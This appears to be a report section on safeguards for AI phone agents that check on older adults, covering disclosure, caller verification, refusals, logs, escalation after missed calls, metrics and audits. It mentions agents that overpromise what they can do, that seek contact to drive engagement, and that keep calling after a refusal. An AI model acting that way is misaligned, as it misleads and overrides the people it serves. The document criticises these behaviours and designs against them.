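Letting people choose the timing seems to help them feel in control. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026), people working on a problem reported feeling similarly in control whether AI help came at intervals they had set or when they pressed a button. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) found no significant difference in perceived control between an AI that started the conversation and one that waited for the user. The AI that started the conversation did so only after people had scrolled past about 20 items, and they could dismiss it with one tap. These results may not carry over to phone calls, because a ringing phone is harder to ignore than a panel on a screen.

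### Disclosure at the start of each call

A recipient who mistakes the agent for a person may confide in it or feel obliged to keep talking. LeadingAge recommends that older adults know "clearly and consistently" when they are dealing with AI. Telling them once isn't enough, because they may forget or no longer see the notice. The warning above Thongbue Wongbandue's chat had scrolled off the screen by the time he needed it. The agent should identify itself as an AI at the start of every call and whenever asked. It should also say who will hear about the conversation, since many people care more about that than about whether the caller is an AI.

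Disclosure corrects a false belief, but it may not weaken a person's attachment to an agent. One woman whom Feng and colleagues interviewed knew that AI had no consciousness, but said hers felt like "a being with a soul and consciousness". Older people who did not choose their agent may react differently. A service could test its disclosure by asking recipients a day later who phoned them and who received a report.

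The agent also has to be accurate about what it can do. In *Having Lunch Now*, Abbas, Wohn and colleagues (2026) found that an agent coaching graduate students on planning their days sometimes promised too much. The same fault would be dangerous in a check-in call. If an agent says "I'll make sure you're all right" to a man whose plan doesn't include emergency response, he may not arrange it himself.

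### A way to verify the caller

A criminal can repeat a disclosure word for word, so the recipient needs another way to tell whether a call is genuine. *Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients* describes a British focus group on automated calls after eye surgery, whose participants knew about phone scams and wanted strong verification. One said of automated calls in English, "I just put the phone down".

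Many companies ring customers and ask for their date of birth, when it is the caller who should prove its identity. This teaches people to give personal details to anyone who calls. An AI agent could instead say a word that the customer chose when signing up, so the customer doesn't have to reveal anything. That would fail if a criminal had stolen the company's records or listened to an earlier call. A customer who has any doubt can hang up and ring the company's number from a card kept by the phone.

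A rule that the agent never asks for money, card numbers or security codes by phone would protect the person being called even if a criminal knew the code word. The focus group asked for verification but did not compare methods, so it is unclear which one older people would remember and use.

### A refusal in ordinary words

A service can act on a refusal at once only if its software recognises it. *Conversational artificial intelligence HeAlth supporT in Atrial Fibrillation Self-Management (CHAT-AF-S)* describes automated calls for an Australian trial with heart patients. If the system doesn't understand an answer, it rephrases the question, and after two attempts it moves on. That is sensible for questions about symptoms, but if the father has said "I've had enough of this" and the system doesn't understand, he will hear the next question. A safer design would end the call after two failures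 and ask an employee to review what he said.

A service can also contact someone again after its agent has understood their refusal. Suppose the father hangs up, the phone system records the call as incomplete, and a separate program dials him again half an hour later. To prevent this, the service has to distinguish a call he ended from one he never answered. A refusal should also cancel any texts and repeat calls already queued.

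People differ on whether one reaction should change how an agent behaves later. In *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (Khan, Ali and Huang, 2026), 16 people reviewed the decisions of an assistant that could speak up while they explored data. One wanted to tell it "Don't stay silent next time", while another did not want a comment about one moment to affect later ones. The father's "not today" may likewise apply only to that day. The agent could ask once, "Shall I ring on Friday as usual?", and pause the calls unless he clearly says yes.

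This rule will sometimes stop calls he wanted, for instance if he was telling the dog to go away. But he would miss only a few chats before turning the calls back on, whereas if the rule missed a real refusal, he would keep getting calls he had already rejected. The evidence for such rules is thin, because Feng and colleagues based their advice about storing refusals on reading the programs and did not test how the programs responded to refusals.

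### A log the recipient can inspect

People contacted by an AI agent often can't see the records, even though they have the most reason to check them. In CareCall, staff at a public institution register the recipient on a website and receive the reports, according to *Beneficial effect of artificial intelligence care call on memory and depression*. If recipients could inspect a log, they could find wrong statements, unauthorised reports and calls made for poor reasons.

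The log should include some decisions not to call. Khan and colleagues' assistant monitored the screen, speech and mouse activity, and showed participants why it had spoken or stayed silent. Before seeing these explanations, some had taken its silence for a delay. All 16 participants agreed that seeing when it had decided to stay silent helped them understand it. But some still disagreed with its decisions, and others couldn't see how it had inferred from their clicks that they were confused. The father would learn more from an entry such as "No movement in the kitchen since eight, usually up by nine" than from "Possible concern detected".

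The study also supports separate controls for monitoring and speaking. Nine participants left all three kinds of monitoring on, but four of them made the assistant ask before helping or kept it silent. They were using the researchers' computer for about 90 minutes and might have chosen differently at home. If the father turns off calls, he should still be able to tell whether the kitchen sensor is running. Some participants also changed how they clicked or spoke so that the assistant could follow them. The father might likewise start walking through the kitchen at nine just to stop the phone from ringing.

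Someone reading a list of events can miss what they reveal together. The father may allow his daughter to be notified each time he answers, with the time and length of the call. After a month, those notices could show her that he is getting up later and talking less, which is close to the mood report he refused. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested a record that explains the combined consequence of an action before a person approves it. Reviewers given this record understood it better and decided faster than reviewers given the same evidence in an ordinary log. They also approved fewer unsafe actions, but the sample was too small to be sure of that difference.

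The log should separate what the father said from what the system concluded. Feng and colleagues found that GAIA, an assistant, treats only the user's own statements as evidence, while Miru, a companion, also stores its model's impressions. They also found that systems delete records differently. Leon, for example, hides a deleted record at once but keeps it for a set period. If the father asks the service to forget something, the log should show him when it will be erased.

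Letting people edit their records has mixed effects. In *Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026), 188 people answered a chatbot's questions about using AI in job interviews. Some could then edit the transcript freely, and others also saw suggestions for removing names, places and other identifying details. The suggestions reduced the personal information people shared, but free editing sometimes led them to add more. A recipient with only a landline would need someone to read the record to him or mail it, and a mailed copy could be read by a relative he is keeping something from.

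### When nobody answers

Someone who doesn't answer a call may be refusing contact or may have fallen. Suppose a service calls 1,000 people every day for ten days. Of those 10,000 calls, about 300 go unanswered for harmless reasons and one because of an emergency. The chance that a missed call means an emergency is therefore about 0.3%.

Now suppose that 80% of the people who missed the first call for harmless reasons answer a second one half an hour later, while the person in trouble can't. Sixty harmless cases remain, so the chance that an unanswered call means an emergency rises to 1 in 61. Suppose also that each person has named a neighbour who can be reached nine times out of ten. The table compares three plans over the ten days.

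| Plan | Needless police visits | Needless visits by a neighbour | Needless police visits per recipient each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police after one missed call | 300 | 0 | 11 |
| A second call, then police | 60 | 0 | 2.2 |
| A second call, then a neighbour, with police if the neighbour is away | 6 | 54 | 0.2 |

Waiting for the second call avoids 240 needless police visits but delays help by half an hour in the one emergency. That delay could be disastrous after a stroke, and somebody might reasonably accept 240 needless visits to avoid it, but police who had to make 30 such visits a day would probably stop treating them as urgent. Contacting the neighbour is usually the better next step, since the neighbour may already know that the man is away for the weekend. If the neighbour can't be reached, the chance of an emergency is still only 1 in 61, because the neighbour's availability doesn't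 depend on whether the man has fallen.

These figures hold only if each missed call is independent of the last. A man who has gone out for the day will miss both calls, so the second may resolve fewer cases than the table shows. And if he let the phone ring because he didn't want to talk, the second call disregards his wishes, and the neighbour's visit disregards them even more.

A service can reduce this ambiguity by letting people say they are well without having a conversation. In *Using a Proactive Telecare System to Support Independence, Health, and Well-Being*, participants pressed an "OK" button every day by a time they had chosen, after an automatic reminder. If they didn't, staff phoned them, then a contact they had named, and finally the emergency services if there seemed to be a critical risk. If 100 of the 300 harmless misses came from people who didn't feel like talking but would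 press such a button, 200 would remain. The trial tested the system as a whole, so it can't show which step helped most.

The escalation plan needs its own consent because, unlike a chat, it tells a neighbour that something may be wrong, and the neighbour might come in with a key or police might break down the door. The father may trust the neighbour but dread a police car outside, or the reverse. He should choose whom the service contacts, in what order and after how long. The neighbour must agree too, since under the third plan each neighbour would get about two needless requests a year. A capable adult may also choose to have no one sent after a missed call, provided he understands that he could lie on the floor until somebody happened to visit.

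Agents need a separate plan for responding to worrying remarks. *Generative AI as interactional infrastructure for meaning-centered care in later life* suggests passing mild concerns to a nurse in a summary that the older person has approved, and asking a named professional to review repeated statements about being a burden. Signs of self-harm, abuse or severe confusion would trigger an immediate response. The paper offers these steps as illustrations, and nobody has validated the thresholds.

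### Measures that replace engagement

A company should remove replies, call length, completed calls, daily streaks and renewals from an agent's objective so that engagement doesn't drive its decisions. Even completed calls, which seem the most respectable of these measures, are weak evidence that people welcome the contact. In the coaching study by Abbas and colleagues, twelve students had two check-ins a day for 14 days, and the log contains 336 conversations, as many as were scheduled, even though the students sometimes resisted or disengaged.

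People who tried the walking coach in *SmartWalkCoach* (2026) asked for occasional prompts and a button to silence them. The paper sensibly suggests sending fewer prompts when people ignore them, but it also suggests sending more when people engage, so someone who answers every message out of politeness would get more of them.

Three other measures come closer to what recipients care about:

| Measure | How to calculate it | How a company could make it look better |
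|---|---|---|
| Unwanted-contact rate | Share of a random sample of contacts that recipients would rather not have had | Leave out people who cancelled |
| Time to honour a refusal | Time from the refusal to the last contact it should have prevented | Fail to record unclear refusals |
| Contact with other people | Days a week on which the recipient talks to a friend, relative or neighbour | Recruit people whose social lives are already improving |

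Leaving out people who cancelled can greatly change the first result. Suppose 1,000 recipients each get the same number of contacts. The 900 who stay call 5% of theirs unwanted, and the 100 who leave call 60% of theirs unwanted. The true rate is 10.5%, about twice what the company would report from those who stayed.

The third measure, social contact, reflects what many older people want from the technology. In *Exploring Expectations, Ethical Dimensions, and Values for Voice-Enabled AI Assistants*, most of their ideas were about using a voice assistant to connect with other people. But the company shouldn't reward the agent for increasing social contact, because the agent might then nag people to go to a lunch club when they are already content. The company can measure social contact in a study and leave it out of the agent's daily decisions.

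Services that respond to emergencies also have to report how many they miss. Tang and colleagues warn that when needs are rare, a system can score well on accuracy by always staying silent. In the missed-call example, a service that never raised an alarm would be right on 9,999 of every 10,000 person-days. Standard usability questionnaires can't replace these reports because researchers validated them only on systems that wait for the user, as Zargham and colleagues point out.

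### What an outside auditor could check

An auditor could begin by checking whether the agent's instructions, payoffs or training rewards favor contact for its own sake. This isn't enough, because the model may have learned from past data to seek replies. The auditor should also test the agent on pairs of situations that differ only in the customer's account. If the agent contacts a customer more often when his free trial is about to end, the company's interests are affecting the decision.

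The auditor could test whether the service respects refusals by setting up accounts for volunteers who refuse in different ways, such as saying "not today, love", mumbling an excuse or hanging up. A service that ignored 1% of refusals would still have about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests in a row (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), so 20 successful tests would prove very little. The auditor could also check the phone company's records for calls missing from the service's own log.

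The auditor, not the agent, should ask recipients, including those who have left, which contacts they didn't want. Tang and colleagues also recommend recording how likely the agent was to choose each action. Evaluators can then use these records to estimate how a more restrained agent would have performed, provided the original agent sometimes held back in similar situations.

### Changes for fluctuating capacity

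Ruth's permission should expire sooner than the father's, perhaps after three months, with a two-week window to renew it. Her refusals take effect at any hour, but her helper should wait for a clear morning to discuss renewal and tell her how recent calls have gone. She may eventually have no clear mornings left, so the helper should ask her early on what she would want then. Without that conversation, the service would have to choose between ending calls she enjoys and continuing them with consent she can no longer renew.

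Ruth can't rely on remembering a secret word, so the rule against asking for money matters more for her. Her missed-call plan also needs different figures. If people like Ruth miss 10% of calls harmlessly, there will be 1,000 harmless misses for each emergency, and they will also miss the second call in 200 of those cases. Her neighbour would get more than three times as many needless requests as the father's neighbour. Because Ruth may answer the phone while badly confused, an answered call shouldn't automatically count as a sign that she is well.

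The measures have to change too. If an auditor asks Ruth in the morning whether she minded last night's call, she may say no because she has forgotten that it frightened her. A better check would combine her answer with what someone who was there observed, or with a recording if she has allowed one.

### What the safeguards cost

Strict consent rules can keep useful calls from people who would have welcomed them. *How generative AI voice agents will transform medicine* describes an AI agent that phoned people about bowel cancer screening. Among Spanish speakers, 18.2% opted in to a home test, compared with 7.1% of English speakers. Some of the people who opted in might never have returned a form agreeing to the call. The paper also suggests checking on older people during heatwaves, when waiting for written permission could lead to deaths. A health service could ask in advance for permission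 to make a few such calls, but it would still miss people who never replied.

Small providers would find the safeguards hardest to staff. By March 2025, CareCall served about 30,000 people through 140 institutions, an average of about 214 each. At the rates in the missed-call example, an institution of that size calling everyone daily would have about six harmless missed calls a day and one emergency every seven weeks, so someone would have to stay alert through about 300 false alarms for each emergency.

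Audits also have fixed costs. If an audit cost $18,000 a year, it would take 1% of revenue at a company with 5,000 customers paying $30 a month, but all of the revenue at a company with 50 such customers. Small providers could share a set of test refusals and a common program for enforcing permissions and quiet hours, with an auditor checking the program once for all of them. They could also offer a simpler service that records only whether people answered, which would leave them no transcripts to protect, no moods to report and far less for an auditor to examine.
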